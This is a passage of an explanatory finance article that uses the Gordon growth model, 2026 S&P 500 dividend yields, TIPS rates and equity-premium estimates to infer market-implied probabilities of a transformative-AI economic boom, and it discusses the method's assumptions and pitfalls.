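# Using the Gordon growth model to infer market-implied probabilities of transformative technological change

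## What the Gordon formula says and what it is asked to reveal

The Gordon growth model is a formula that links a share's price to the dividend it will pay next year, the yearly return investors require from it, and the rate at which they expect the dividend to grow. Analysts mostly use it to estimate what a share should cost, but anyone who knows the price can also use it to work out how much growth would justify that price. Economists have recently begun to ask whether this second use can show if investors expect artificial intelligence to transform the economy. Investors who expected that would presumably also expect companies to earn and pay out far more, and would bid up share prices today.

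The answer depends partly on what counts as a transformation. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, a note for a foundation that funds work on AI risk, reserves the term for AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Because readers kept picturing something smaller, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. On that chart, the change after the Industrial Revolution is much larger than the changes from the Black Death or the two world wars. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, sets a measurable threshold of growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) at least three to five times the historical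 rate. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, treat faster growth and human extinction as two outcomes that would both move financial prices. The Gordon formula applies most directly to the growth case, because it values a stream of dividends, which extinction would end.

### A price as a sum of dividends

A dividend is cash that a company pays to its shareholders. Someone who buys a share and keeps it is buying a stream of future dividends, and money received in the future is worth less than the same amount today. The present value of a future payment is what that payment is worth today. If an investor can earn 7 percent a year elsewhere, a payment of 1.07 due in a year has a present value of 1, because 1 invested today would grow to 1.07.

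The 7 percent in this example is the discount rate, r, which for shares is the sum of the real interest rate and the equity premium. The real interest rate is the return on a safe bond after inflation, which economists usually measure using inflation-protected US Treasury bonds (TIPS). The equity premium is the extra yearly return that investors want for holding shares instead of safe bonds, because the payments from shares might disappoint. A real interest rate of 2 percent and an equity premium of 5 percent give a discount rate of 7 percent. Because this rate excludes inflation, the growth rate used with it must too.

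Now let next year's dividend be D, and let it grow at a constant rate g every year after that. The price P is the sum of all the present values:

P = D/(1 + r) + D(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + D(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + …

The series never ends, but it has a simple sum. Each term equals the one before it multiplied by the same factor, x = (1 + g)/(1 + r). Rubinstein (2006), in *A History of the Theory of Investments*, gives a short proof that rests on this. Multiply the whole series by x, and the result is the same series without its first term. Subtract it from the original and only the first term survives, so P(1 − x) = D/(1 + r). Since 1 − x equals (r − g)/(1 + r), the two factors of 1 + r cancel and leave

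P = D/(r − g).

This is the Gordon formula. Rearranging it gives D/P = r − g, so the dividend yield (the dividend as a fraction of the price) equals the discount rate minus the growth rate.

With a dividend of 1 and a discount rate of 7 percent, a share is worth 20 if investors expect growth of 2 percent, 50 if they expect 5 percent, and 100 if they expect 6 percent. Going from 5 to 6 percent doubles the price because it halves the gap between r and g. Higher growth also makes the price depend more on distant dividends. Dividends due more than fifty years from now account for about 9 percent of the price at 2 percent growth and about 63 percent at 6 percent growth. A high price relative to dividends therefore reflects expectations about the very distant future, which is one reason to hope that it might hold information about a technology whose largest effects have yet to come. It is also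 a reason for caution, since no one has much evidence about dividends in the 2080s.

### Williams, Gordon and Shapiro

Rubinstein considers it a mistake to name the formula after Gordon, because John Burr Williams had already published it, in slightly different notation, in *The Theory of Investment Value* (1938). Williams argued that a share is worth the present value of its dividends and that earnings matter only as a means of paying them. He also noted that the price is finite only if the growth rate is below the discount rate.

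Myron Gordon and Eli Shapiro, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, popularized the formula eighteen years later, for a different purpose. In *Capital Equipment Analysis* (1956), they sought the minimum return that a company should demand of a new factory or machine. Their answer was the return that the stock market already required of the company's shares, which they found by rearranging the formula so that the required return equals the dividend yield plus the growth rate. Growth was an input, which they estimated from company accounts by multiplying the share of profits that a firm kept by the return it earned on its book value. A firm that retains half its profits and earns 10 percent on its book value should grow at 5 percent.

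To infer a technological boom from prices, analysts solve the same equation for growth instead of the required return, which they now assume. The algebra is valid, but this approach lacks the independent check that Gordon and Shapiro had. They could compare their growth figure with a company's accounts, whereas no accounts exist for growth that a future technology might bring.

### What has to hold for the formula to work

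The formula assumes that the growth and discount rates stay constant for ever. Gordon and Shapiro conceded that dividends will certainly not grow uniformly. They defended the assumption by arguing that nobody had a better way to estimate future dividends, and that discounting shrinks the effect of errors about distant years. This defence is good for a company growing at 2 percent against a discount rate of 7 percent. It is much weaker if the company grows at 6 percent, because most of its value then lies beyond the fiftieth year.

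Uncertainty about the growth rate causes a subtler problem. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) explains, in a discussion of technology shares, that more uncertainty about growth means a higher value. Using the numbers above, suppose investors think that permanent growth of 2 percent and of 6 percent are equally likely, and discount at 7 percent either way. The share is worth 20 in one case and 100 in the other, so they would pay 60. Their average growth forecast is 4 percent, but the formula gives a price of only 33 at that rate. Someone who ran the formula backwards from the price of 60 would report expected growth of about 5.3 percent. This estimate is too high, even though the investors made no mistake, because it uses one growth rate to represent two possible futures. The same problem arises with a technological boom that may or may not happen.

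Assuming a constant discount rate is no safer. Gordon (1959) argued in *Dividends, Earnings, and Stock Prices* that investors discount distant payments more heavily because those payments are more uncertain. Fast-growing shares have more of their value in the far future, so the single rate r that fits a share's price should rise with its growth rate g. If so, inferring growth from a high price while holding r at its ordinary level would understate the growth that investors expect, because at a given price each percentage point added to r adds a point to the implied g.

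The formula also requires r to exceed g. If dividends grew faster than the discount rate, each term in the series would be larger than the last and the sum would be infinite. With growth of 10 percent and a discount rate of 7 percent, the formula gives a meaningless price of minus 33 times the dividend. This condition hardly matters for ordinary companies, but it limits what the method can find about transformative AI. A share that pays any dividend has a positive yield, and the growth rate inferred from its price is the discount rate minus that yield, so it is always below the discount rate. An analyst who assumes a discount rate of 7 percent can never infer growth of 10 percent, however high share prices climb. Faster growth can enter only as a temporary burst, or as a sudden jump whose average effect over many years stays below the discount rate.

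Finally, the formula treats dividends as the whole return, even though most shareholders expect to sell some day. The St. Louis Fed's *The relation between stock prices, dividend growth and stock returns* (2021) shows why this can still be valid. Its derivation starts from the definition of a return, which implies that today's price equals next year's price plus next year's dividend, divided by one plus the return. Next year's price can be written the same way, as can the price in every later year. Substituting each into the one before gradually replaces the resale price with dividends, until all that remains of it is a term in the remote future. The formula follows only if the present value of that term shrinks to zero. It does not shrink when people buy shares solely because they expect to sell them at a higher price, and the price grows at the discount rate year after year. That is a bubble,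 and anyone using the formula to infer growth from the price would mistake it for high expected growth.

Retained profits are less of a problem in principle, since a company can invest them and pay larger dividends later. Gordon tested whether investors see it that way, using data on 164 companies in four industries in 1951 and 1954. Among food companies in 1954, an extra dollar of dividends was associated with a share price about $16 higher, and an extra dollar of retained earnings with one less than $6 higher. The gap was statistically significant in seven of the eight samples. Gordon took this as evidence that investors buy shares for their dividends, including the growth that retained profits make possible, and that they value this growth cautiously. The formula cannot be applied to a company that pays no dividend, as Malkiel and Cragg (1970) observed, because there is no yield to compare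 with the discount rate. It is therefore better suited to a broad index of shares than to a young AI firm.

### From a price to a forecast

Getting from a share index to a statement about AI takes three steps, and each one adds assumptions to those before it.

The step from price to growth uses only the Gordon formula. With a discount rate of 7 percent, an index that yields 2 percent has an implied dividend growth rate of 5 percent a year.

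To turn implied growth into a probability, we have to assume how fast dividends would grow without a boom and how much a boom would add. Suppose normal growth is 2 percent and a boom would double dividends at once. The extra 3 percentage points of implied growth then correspond to a 3 percent chance of a boom each year, because a 3 percent chance of a 100 percent gain adds 3 percent on average. If a boom would quadruple dividends, a 1 percent chance each year would fit the same price.

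The step from the probability of a boom to a forecast of total output requires a model of how much of the economy the boom affects and how quickly companies build the equipment to exploit it, because dividends on listed shares are only a small part of national income. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, carry out all three steps for AI and estimate a long-run boom probability of about 4 percent a year.

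Numbers derived through such a chain are usually called "market-implied", a term that is easily misread because investors may never have thought of them. Market-implied growth of 5 percent is the growth rate that makes the formula match the observed price, given a discount rate of 7 percent and the formula's other assumptions. With a discount rate of 8 percent, the same price implies growth of 6 percent.

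It is also unclear whose expectations the price would reflect. Williams thought the most optimistic buyers end up owning all of a company's shares, so the least optimistic of those owners sets the price. Rubinstein gives the modern view, in which investors hold many different shares and the price depends on the average holder's beliefs and preferences. Preferences matter because a payment is worth more to investors in a future where they are poor than in one where they are rich. A probability inferred from prices therefore combines how likely an outcome is with how much people would value money if it happened.

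Even a perfect reading of investors' beliefs would not show whether those beliefs are right. In an online post that preceded their paper, Chow and colleagues argued that the low long-term interest rates of the time did not fit with the early arrival of advanced AI. Either transformative AI was decades away, they wrote, or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. High share prices are similarly ambiguous, since investors could be right to expect transformative AI or they may be too optimistic. Wachter and Wachter make a similar point about corporate spending on AI. In their model, this spending reveals the productivity boom that managers believe has happened, but it cannot establish that the boom has happened.

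The Gordon formula can't identify why investors expect growth. They might expect dividends to rise quickly because of AI, lower taxes, weaker competition or a larger share of income going to profits, and the dividend yield would be the same in every case. To attribute the growth to AI, the analyst has to bring in assumptions from outside the formula about the size of the boom and the normal rate of growth.

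## Reading expected growth off a price

Solving the Gordon formula for growth gives g = r − D/P, where r is the discount rate and D/P is the dividend yield. Anyone can look up the yield to within a couple of tenths of a percentage point. The discount rate makes up most of the answer, but it has to be estimated because it includes the equity premium.

Wachter and Wachter applied the formula to the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies. In May 2026 the index traded at about 94 times its yearly dividends, a yield of 1.06 percent. They added an equity premium of 5 percent to the 2.7 percent yield on 30-year TIPS, rounded the sum of 7.7 percent to about 8, and subtracted the dividend yield. The result was real dividend growth of about 7 percent a year, or 6.6 percent without the rounding.

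The table shows how implied growth moves, point for point, with the discount rate while the price stays the same.

| Discount rate (r) | Equity premium this assumes, if the real interest rate is 2.7% | Implied growth (g) | Years for dividends to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.3% | 3.9% | 18 |
| 5.5% | 2.8% | 4.4% | 16 |
| 6% | 3.3% | 4.9% | 14 |
| 6.5% | 3.8% | 5.4% | 13 |
| 7% | 4.3% | 5.9% | 12 |
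| 7.5% | 4.8% | 6.4% | 11 |
| 8% | 5.3% | 6.9% | 10 |

Over fifty years, dividends would multiply by about 7 at the top of the table and by about 29 at the bottom.

At today's yields, implied growth is about one percentage point below the assumed discount rate, so the price has little influence on it. If the S&P 500 lost half its value while dividends and the discount rate stayed the same, the yield would double to 2.1 percent, and at a discount rate of 8 percent implied growth would fall only from 6.9 to 5.9 percent. Multpl's *S&P 500 Dividend Yield* puts the long-run average yield at 4.21 percent. Prices would have to fall by about three quarters for the yield to return to that level, and implied growth would still be 3.8 percent.

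### The dividend yield

Published yields for the spring of 2026 differ slightly. Multpl had 1.20 percent for 2 April, S&P Global's *Why Dividend and Capital Return Strategies Have Stood Out in 2026* (2026) has 1.12 percent for 30 April, and US500's *S&P 500 Dividend Yield* has 1.06 percent for 18 May, the figure that Wachter and Wachter use. Some of the difference comes from daily changes in share prices, and some from which dividends are counted. Multpl divides the past twelve months' dividends by the price, but for dates after December 2025 it still uses the dividends paid up to that month. In early November, finanzen.at's *3 Stocks Yielding Triple the S&P 500 to Buy in November* (2026) gave a yield of 1.1 percent, so the yield has barely changed since May.

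All of these are trailing yields, based on dividends that companies have already paid, whereas D in the Gordon formula is next year's dividend. IndexArb's *Dividend Yield for Stocks in the S&P 500* instead estimates what each company in the index will pay over the coming year. Algebra can also correct a trailing yield, y. Next year's dividend is this year's multiplied by 1 + g, so y(1 + g) = r − g, which rearranges to g = (r − y)/(1 + y). With a discount rate of 8 percent and a trailing yield of 1.06 percent, the correction lowers implied growth from 6.94 percent to 6.87 percent, which is too small a change to matter.

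In January, S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026), the company that runs the S&P 500, expected the index's dividends to rise by a mid-single-digit percentage in 2026. After inflation that is perhaps 3 percent, less than half the implied rate. If real dividends grew at 3 percent for ten years and then at a faster constant rate, that later rate would have to be about 7.3 percent to justify a price of 94 times dividends at a discount rate of 8 percent. A slow decade adds only 0.3 to 0.4 points to the growth required afterwards, because so little of the price depends on the next ten years of dividends. For the same reason, an analyst could learn very little from disappointing dividends in the late 2020s about whether the price was justified.

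A low index yield can also reflect which companies are in the index. The Corner (2026) quotes Adam Parker of Trivariate Research as saying that 56.5 percent of the companies pay a dividend, about the same share as over the past 25 years. Parker attributes the falling yield to the largest companies, which pay small dividends or none. When a company's yield is zero, its implied growth equals the discount rate at any price, so as such companies take up more of the index, its implied growth moves towards the assumed discount rate.

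### The real interest rate

The safe part of the discount rate is easier to observe, although TIPS yields depend on the bond's maturity. On 23 November 2026, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), a German market report, TIPS yielded 2.58 percent over five years, 2.78 percent over ten and 3.19 percent over thirty. The thirty-year bond suits shares best because their dividends stretch far into the future, but even it is too short. With an 8 percent discount rate and 6.9 percent growth, about three quarters of the index's value comes from dividends due after the thirtieth year, beyond the maturity of any TIPS.

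The thirty-year yield has climbed quickly. It averaged 2.58 percent in December 2025 and 2.66 percent in April 2026, according to ALFRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*. Repeating Wachter and Wachter's calculation with November's figures gives implied growth of 7.1 percent, from a 3.19 percent real interest rate plus a 5 percent premium minus a 1.1 percent dividend yield. That is half a point above the unrounded figure for May.

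The S&P 500 fell 3.5 percent, from 7,667 on 2 September to 7,401 on 2 December, according to the German market bulletin *Schwacher Handel* (2026). Over roughly the same period, the yield at auctions of ten-year TIPS rose from 2.65 to 2.90 percent (*US-Inflationsanleihen*, 2026). With the equity premium fixed, the formula implies that expected growth rose by about 0.2 percentage points, but it would be a mistake to conclude from this that investors grew more hopeful.

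Whether that inference is reasonable depends on why bond yields rose. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, shows that most of the rise in ten-year Treasury yields between late February and September was in real yields, which rules out higher expected inflation as the main cause. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, links the highest real borrowing costs in more than a decade to heavy bond sales by AI companies and governments. Kroll (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has credited a stronger growth outlook and demand for capital to invest in AI. Expected growth can push up interest rates, so Bessent may be partly right. But to the extent that government borrowing raised yields, the extra implied growth is an artefact of holding the premium fixed.

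Mixing real and nominal figures causes larger errors. Kroll, whose cost-of-capital figures many valuation specialists use, recommends adding its equity premium of 5 percent to the yield on ordinary 20-year Treasury bonds, which was 5.27 percent on 1 September. That gives a discount rate of about 10.3 percent and implied growth of 9.2 percent, but both include inflation. To get real growth, the analyst has to subtract the inflation investors expect.

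One common measure of expected inflation is the gap between the yields on ordinary and inflation-protected bonds (TIPS) of the same length. At the November auction the gap was 2.15 percent for ten-year bonds, and subtracting it from 9.2 percent leaves real growth of about 7 percent. David Enna, who writes the Tipswatch site, considers 2.15 percent a highly unlikely forecast, and prices in October were 3.8 percent higher than a year before. If investors really expect 3 percent inflation, real growth is about 6.2 percent. The TIPS route needs no inflation forecast, but it isn't obvious whether investors compare shares with TIPS or with ordinary Treasuries when they decide how much extra return they want. In late November an ordinary ten-year Treasury yielded 4.92 percent, a real return of only 1.9 percent if inflation averages 3 percent, while the inflation-protected bond yielded 2.78 percent.

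### Estimates of the equity premium

The usual way to estimate the premium is to average how much shares have beaten Treasury securities in the past. Damodaran, in *The Price of Risk*, finds that at the start of 2026 this method could give anything from 5.5 to 14.5 percent for the United States, depending on the period, the type of average and the choice of safe asset. With a real interest rate of 2.7 percent and May's dividend yield, the low end implies growth of 7.1 percent and the high end 16.1 percent, which would more than quadruple dividends every decade. Damodaran also objects that a crash lowers the average past return just when frightened investors are demanding a higher one.

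Damodaran instead estimates the premium from the current price. He takes the cash that companies are paying out, forecasts its growth, and finds the discount rate at which the present value of that cash equals the level of the index. Subtracting the Treasury yield gives the "implied" premium. It was 4.23 percent at the start of 2026 and 4.51 percent on 13 March, after war in the Middle East had pushed up oil prices. It was 4.36 percent on 1 May in Deep Store's *IMPLIED_ERP*, a copy of Damodaran's monthly series. A 4.36 percent premium would put implied growth at 6.0 percent, about two thirds of a point lower than a 5 percent premium does.

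Even this one method gives a wide range of premiums. For 1 December 2025, Damodaran published five estimates, from 3.59 percent using normalised earnings and payouts to 5.83 percent using the average cash yield of the previous ten years. In May's calculation, those two premiums would imply growth of 5.2 and 7.5 percent.

Some commentators skip the growth forecast and compare the earnings yield (a year's profits divided by the price) with the yield on Treasury bonds. InvestorPlace's *The Market's Negative Risk Premium Warning* gives an example in which shares at about 31 times earnings have an earnings yield of 3.2 percent, less than the 4.16 percent on ten-year Treasuries. This gives a risk premium of about minus 0.9 percent and implied growth of less than 1 percent. Damodaran explains that the earnings yield can stand in for the expected return only if earnings do not grow, or if their growth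 adds no value, so this comparison cannot be used to measure expected growth.

Other researchers ask people which premium they use. *Expert Estimates of 2025 Country Equity Risk Premiums and Risk-free Rates* (LeCompte) describes a survey that Fernandez, Garcia and Acin emailed to professors, analysts and company managers around the world in April 2025. But practitioners tend to take their number from someone else, so a survey can count the same estimate many times. In a September 2025 survey reported in Kroll's *An Evolving World Order* (2025), almost half of the participants relied on Kroll's own recommended figure and 45 percent on its historical average. Almost a quarter used Kroll's "supply-side" estimate, which builds up the return from what companies can be expected to earn and pay, and a similar share took Damodaran's implied premium into account.

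Wachter and Wachter's equity premium of 5 percent matches Kroll's recommendation. It is above most of Damodaran's recent figures and below his historical range. That makes it defensible, but 4 percent is also defensible and would lower implied growth by one percentage point.

### Premiums that already contain a growth forecast

Damodaran's implied premium can't be used to find expected growth, because it is itself calculated from expected earnings growth, along with the cash yield and the long-term bond rate, according to NYU Stern's description of the data.

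Reading expected growth off a price is circular if the discount rate was itself derived from a growth forecast. An analyst believes dividends will grow at 4 percent and observes a yield of 1.06 percent. The Gordon formula gives a discount rate of 5.06 percent, which is a premium of 2.36 percent over a real interest rate of 2.7 percent. A colleague adds this "market-implied" premium back to 2.7 percent, subtracts the yield and concludes that the market expects growth of 4 percent. The colleague has only recovered the analyst's belief, and would have found 6 percent if the analyst had started from 6 percent.

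Two features of Damodaran's model make the circularity harder to see. The model uses one growth rate for the early years and another for later ones, so working backwards with a single rate returns a blend of the two. It also counts share buybacks as cash paid to investors, so subtracting only the dividend yield from the model's discount rate gives the assumed growth plus the buyback yield. That sum looks like a new finding because it doesn't appear in the original forecast.

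A premium drawn from past returns avoids this problem, since calculating it requires no forecast of AI profits. But when Damodaran compared several kinds of estimate with what shares went on to earn over one, five and ten years, the historical premium did worst, because returns tended to be lower after it had been high. The implied premium did best at five and ten years, although with large errors. None of the estimates predicted the next year well. The implied premium therefore has the better record, but calculating it already requires a forecast of the growth that the analyst is trying to infer.

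Averaging the implied premiums of earlier years, which are based on past prices and forecasts, might help, but it assumes that investors still demand a similar premium, and the premium varies a lot. In the monthly series, which begins in September 2008, it has ranged from 3.91 to 7.68 percent, and it nearly doubled within two months in the autumn of 2008. The May 2026 premium is near the bottom of that range. Investors may have become less worried about risk, in which case high prices need not mean that they expect a boom.

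The index company MSCI interprets such prices this way. It calculates the premium that would reconcile share prices with forecasts for the economy, and treats a low premium as a sign of lower long-term returns and a greater risk of a fall. Wachter and Wachter hold the premium at 5 percent and attribute the same high prices to growth. The dividend yield gives only the difference between r and g, so it cannot determine both. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, describe the wider version of this difficulty, which economists call the joint-test problem. Any test of whether a price is too high also tests the analyst's assumed discount rate and cash flows, so a share may look overpriced only because the analyst's model is wrong.

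### Buybacks and new shares

Companies also pay shareholders by buying back shares. The dividend yield excludes these buybacks, but they affect the growth of dividends per share, which is what g measures in a calculation based on that yield.

Suppose the companies in an index are together worth $10,000, divided into 100 shares at $100 each, and pay $106 in dividends this year, or $1.06 per share. They also spend $150 buying back 1.5 shares. If they pay the same $106 next year, each of the 98.5 remaining shares receives about $1.076, so dividends per share grow by about 1.5 percent although total dividends stay the same. More generally, growth in dividends per share is roughly growth in total dividends plus the net buyback yield, which is the money spent on buybacks minus the money raised by issuing shares, as a fraction of market value.

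With a discount rate of 8 percent and a dividend yield of 1.06 percent, the implied growth in dividends per share is 6.9 percent. Subtracting a net buyback yield of 1.5 percent gives growth in total payouts of about 5.4 percent. The Gordon formula gives the same answer if D is all the cash that shareholders receive and P is the value of the whole index, since 8 − (1.06 + 1.5) is about 5.4.

Total growth is the relevant number for studying a technological boom, because a boom would raise the cash that companies generate, whereas buybacks only divide that cash among fewer shares. Wachter and Wachter write that their calculation "asks only at what rate aggregate cash flows compound", but a dividend yield that leaves out buybacks gives the per-share rate. Including buybacks would put their boom probability nearer 3 percent a year than 4.

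The net figure of 1.5 percent is in line with the available data. Companies in the S&P 500 spent a record $1.020 trillion on buybacks in the year to September 2025, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *S&P 500 Q3 2025 Buybacks Post Modest 6.2% Gain* (2025). That is 1.7 percent of the index's value in early 2026, $58.4 trillion (YCharts, *S&P 500 Earnings Yield Forward Estimate*), before subtracting new shares. The US government's 1 percent tax on each company's net buybacks gives an estimate of the total after new shares. Over those twelve months the tax came to 0.44 percent of reported earnings, so net buybacks must have been about 44 percent of earnings. Earnings were 3.5 percent of the index's value, so net buybacks were about 1.5 percent of it.

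A company can raise its implied growth per share by shifting payouts from dividends to buybacks, with no change in its price, its business or anyone's expectations. If it pays out 2.56 percent of its value entirely as dividends, a discount rate of 8 percent implies growth of 5.4 percent. If it then switches 1.5 percentage points of that to buybacks, its dividend yield falls to 1.06 percent and implied growth per share rises to 6.9 percent. A similar shift was under way in 2025, when S&P Dow Jones Indices (2025) expected buybacks to grow by nearly 10 percent and dividends by about half that.

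Buybacks are also much less steady than dividends, so it is a strong assumption that they will stay at 1.5 percent for ever. They fell by 20.1 percent in the second quarter of 2025 and rose by 6.2 percent in the third. Technology companies that need money for data centres could cut them further or sell new shares. If companies in the index issued new shares worth a net 1 percent of its value each year, the adjustment would change sign, and growth of 6.9 percent per share would mean total dividends growing at 7.9 percent. The new shareholders would receive the difference in return for their investment.

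## Turning expected growth into a probability

An analyst who assumes a discount rate can use a share price to solve for one unknown, the growth rate. A possible technological boom adds at least two more unknowns, its probability and its size, and a single price can't determine both. The implied probability therefore depends heavily on the kind of boom the analyst assumes.

Wachter and Wachter acknowledge this, writing that they identify their long-run boom probability "taking the boom size as given". They estimate the size separately, from technology companies' capital spending, and find that one boom multiplies productivity in the AI sector by 2.69. Two booms multiply it by about 7.2.

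Those two sizes can serve as test cases for an index that trades at 94 times its dividends, as the S&P 500 did in May 2026. Suppose that investors discount at 6 percent and would expect dividends to grow at 2 percent if no boom happened. That discount rate is lower than the 8 percent that Wachter and Wachter use, and leaves 3.3 points for the equity premium. Normal growth alone would then justify a price of 1/(0.06 − 0.02) = 25 times dividends, so the prospect of a boom has to explain the other 69.

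### Booms that keep coming

The simplest scenario lets booms recur. Each year there is a chance p that dividends jump at once to J times their previous level, where J is the boom size, and this chance stays the same however many booms have already happened. A boom adds J − 1 times the current dividend, so booms add p(J − 1) to yearly growth on average. After a boom the future looks just as it did before, except that dividends start from a higher level. The price-dividend ratio therefore never changes, and the Gordon formula still applies. With normal growth written as g₀, it becomes

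P/D = 1/(r − g₀ − p(J − 1)).

For P/D to equal 94, the denominator must be 1.06 percent, so p(J − 1) must be 2.94 percentage points. If J is 2.69, p is about 1.7 percent a year, or one boom every 58 years on average. If J is 7.2, p is only 0.47 percent, or one boom in about 210 years. A boom that raised dividends by 10 percent would need a 29 percent chance each year, which sounds more like the ordinary business cycle than a transformation. All three combinations give the same price because only the product of p and J − 1 enters the formula.

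The price rises faster as p increases. With a boom size of 2.69, a chance of 1 percent a year gives a price of 43 times dividends, and a chance of 2 percent gives 161. The denominator reaches zero at about 2.4 percent. Doubling the index to 188 times dividends would therefore raise p only from 1.7 to 2.1 percent. The other inputs matter more, since adding one percentage point to the discount rate, or subtracting one from normal growth, raises p by 0.6 points. At a discount rate of 8 percent, p would be 2.9 percent.

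### A single boom

Someone who thinks of AI as one great transition, like the Industrial Revolution, would not expect it to happen again every few decades. Suppose, then, that only one boom can ever occur. Afterwards dividends grow at 2 percent for ever, so the index is worth k = 1/(r − g₀) = 25 times the new, higher dividend. Until the boom comes, investors receive the dividend D and normal growth of g₀P, and each year there is a chance p that the price jumps from P to JkD. Together these have to provide the return that investors require:

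rP = D + g₀P + p(JkD − P).

Collecting the terms in P and dividing by D gives

P/D = (1 + pJk)/(r − g₀ + p).

With a boom size of 7.2, this becomes 94 = (1 + 180p)/(0.04 + p), and p is about 3.2 percent a year. That is nearly seven times the probability for a boom of the same size that can recur, because the price no longer includes the value of any later booms.

A single boom that multiplies dividends by 2.69 cannot produce a price of 94 times today's dividend at any probability. Even if investors were certain it was about to happen, they would pay no more than about 67 times today's dividend (2.69 × 25). The smallest single boom that could justify the price would multiply dividends by 3.76, and it would have to be imminent.

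| Boom size (J) | Chance per year if booms recur | Chance per year if only one boom can happen |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9% | No probability fits |
| 2.69 | 1.7% | No probability fits |
| 5 | 0.73% | 8.9% |
| 7.2 | 0.47% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 1.8% |
| 20 | 0.15% | 0.7% |

The single-boom scenario is also much more sensitive to the discount rate. At 7 percent instead of 6, the index would be worth only 20 times dividends after the boom, and the implied chance of a 7.2-fold boom would rise from 3.2 to 7.4 percent a year. At 8 percent, it would be about 18 percent. The chance of a recurring boom less than doubles between 6 and 8 percent. Since both rates are defensible, a forecaster who believes in a single boom can infer little from the price except that the boom would have to be very large.

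### Two growth paths

A boom need not arrive as a sudden jump on an unknown date. Investors might instead believe that the economy is already on one of two paths, without knowing which. On the normal path dividends grow at 2 percent for ever, and the index is worth 25 times dividends. On the fast path they grow for ever at a higher rate, g₁, and it is worth 1/(r − g₁). If investors give the fast path a probability q, they will pay the weighted average:

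P/D = q/(r − g₁) + (1 − q)/(r − g₀).

If fast growth is 5 percent, the index is worth 100 times dividends, and q has to be 92 percent to produce a price of 94. At 5.5 percent the index is worth 200 and q is 39 percent. At 5.9 percent it is worth 1,000 and q is 7 percent. Raising the assumed growth rate by less than one percentage point therefore lowers q from 92 to 7 percent, and it is hard to imagine what evidence an analyst could use to choose between 5.5 and 5.9 percent as the rate at which dividends will grow forever.

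The probability q is investors' confidence that fast growth has already begun, whereas p is the chance that a boom begins in any given year. To compare them, a forecaster has to choose a horizon. A recurring boom with a 1.7 percent chance each year has about a 16 percent chance of happening at least once in ten years. For a single boom at 3.2 percent a year, the ten-year chance is a little over a quarter.

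The choice of scenario also affects how much a change in the market changes the implied probability. Suppose the index lost half its value while dividends and the discount rate stayed the same. The chance of a recurring boom of 2.69 would fall only from 1.7 to 1.1 percent a year. The chance of a single boom of 7.2 would fall from 3.2 to 0.7 percent, and the probability of a fast path with 5.5 percent growth would fall from 39 to 13 percent. Forecasters using different scenarios could therefore disagree about whether investors had nearly given up on a boom.

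### Why uncertainty raises the price

Solving for a single growth rate instead of two possible paths gives 4.94 percent. The average growth rate investors expect could be much lower, depending on the fast path. It is 4.8 percent if the fast path grows at 5 percent, 3.4 percent if it grows at 5.5 percent, and 2.3 percent if it grows at 5.9 percent. In the last case, investors pay nearly four times the normal price even though they expect barely more than normal growth on average.

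This happens because 1/(r − g) is a convex function of g, so a rise in growth adds more to the price than an equal fall takes away. The effect grows as the range of possible growth rates widens. In an example from Advisor Perspectives, a share pays $1, the discount rate is 10 percent and average growth is 5 percent. The share is worth $20.83 if growth is equally likely to be 4 or 6 percent, and $55.56 if it is equally likely to be 1 or 9 percent.

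The effect also grows quickly as average growth approaches the discount rate. Suppose growth is equally likely to be one percentage point above or below its average. This uncertainty raises the price from 25 to 26.7 times dividends if average growth is four points below the discount rate, and from 50 to 66.7 times dividends if it is two points below.

*Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (Pastor and Veronesi, 2004) uses convexity to argue that technology shares had not necessarily been overpriced. Critics who calculated that the companies would need implausibly fast growth to justify their prices had treated growth as known. In the paper's example, a share trades at 50 times dividends and investors discount at 20 percent. Growth must be 18 percent to justify that price if investors know the rate, but an average of 13.06 percent is enough if they consider every rate within a range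 equally likely, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points.

The example is correct, but nearly all of the effect comes from the top of the range. To reproduce the example's numbers, the range has to run from about 6.1 to about 19.99 percent, just short of the discount rate. About half the price then comes from the 3 percent of outcomes with the fastest growth. If investors ruled out growth above 19 percent, most of the effect would disappear. Pastor and Veronesi note that the average price exists only if investors give no weight to growth rates at or above the discount rate.

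We also cannot observe how uncertain investors are. Cremers and Yan offered a test of the convexity argument. Pastor and Veronesi (2016), in *Uncertainty and Valuations*, rejected the test but agreed that economists should think harder about measurement. Because uncertainty can also explain a high price, it is harder to infer a boom from one. A price of 94 times dividends might reflect confidence in strong growth or a small chance of spectacular growth.

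The two explanations differ in what should happen next. If the fast path has 5.5 percent growth and a 39 percent probability, news that settles the matter will send the price either up to 200 or down to 25. The fall, of almost three quarters, is more likely even though investors judged the odds correctly. A crash after a technology boom is therefore weak evidence that the earlier price was a mistake. Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, make the related point that convexity can make prices rise further and then fall further than in models where investors have nothing to learn. They dispute a separate theory of bubbles from Pastor and Veronesi (2009), in which prices fall because widespread adoption makes a new technology riskier to own.

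### Growth close to the discount rate

In 1957 the economist David Durand compared growth shares to a gambling puzzle, the St. Petersburg paradox. *The St. Petersburg Paradox and Capital Asset Pricing* (Eisdorfer and Giaccotto, 2014) describes a game in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if this takes one toss, $4 if two, $8 if three, and so on. Each extra toss halves the chance and doubles the prize, so every possible length of game adds $1 to the average prize, and the total is infinite. Yet people typically offer between $2 and $25 to play.

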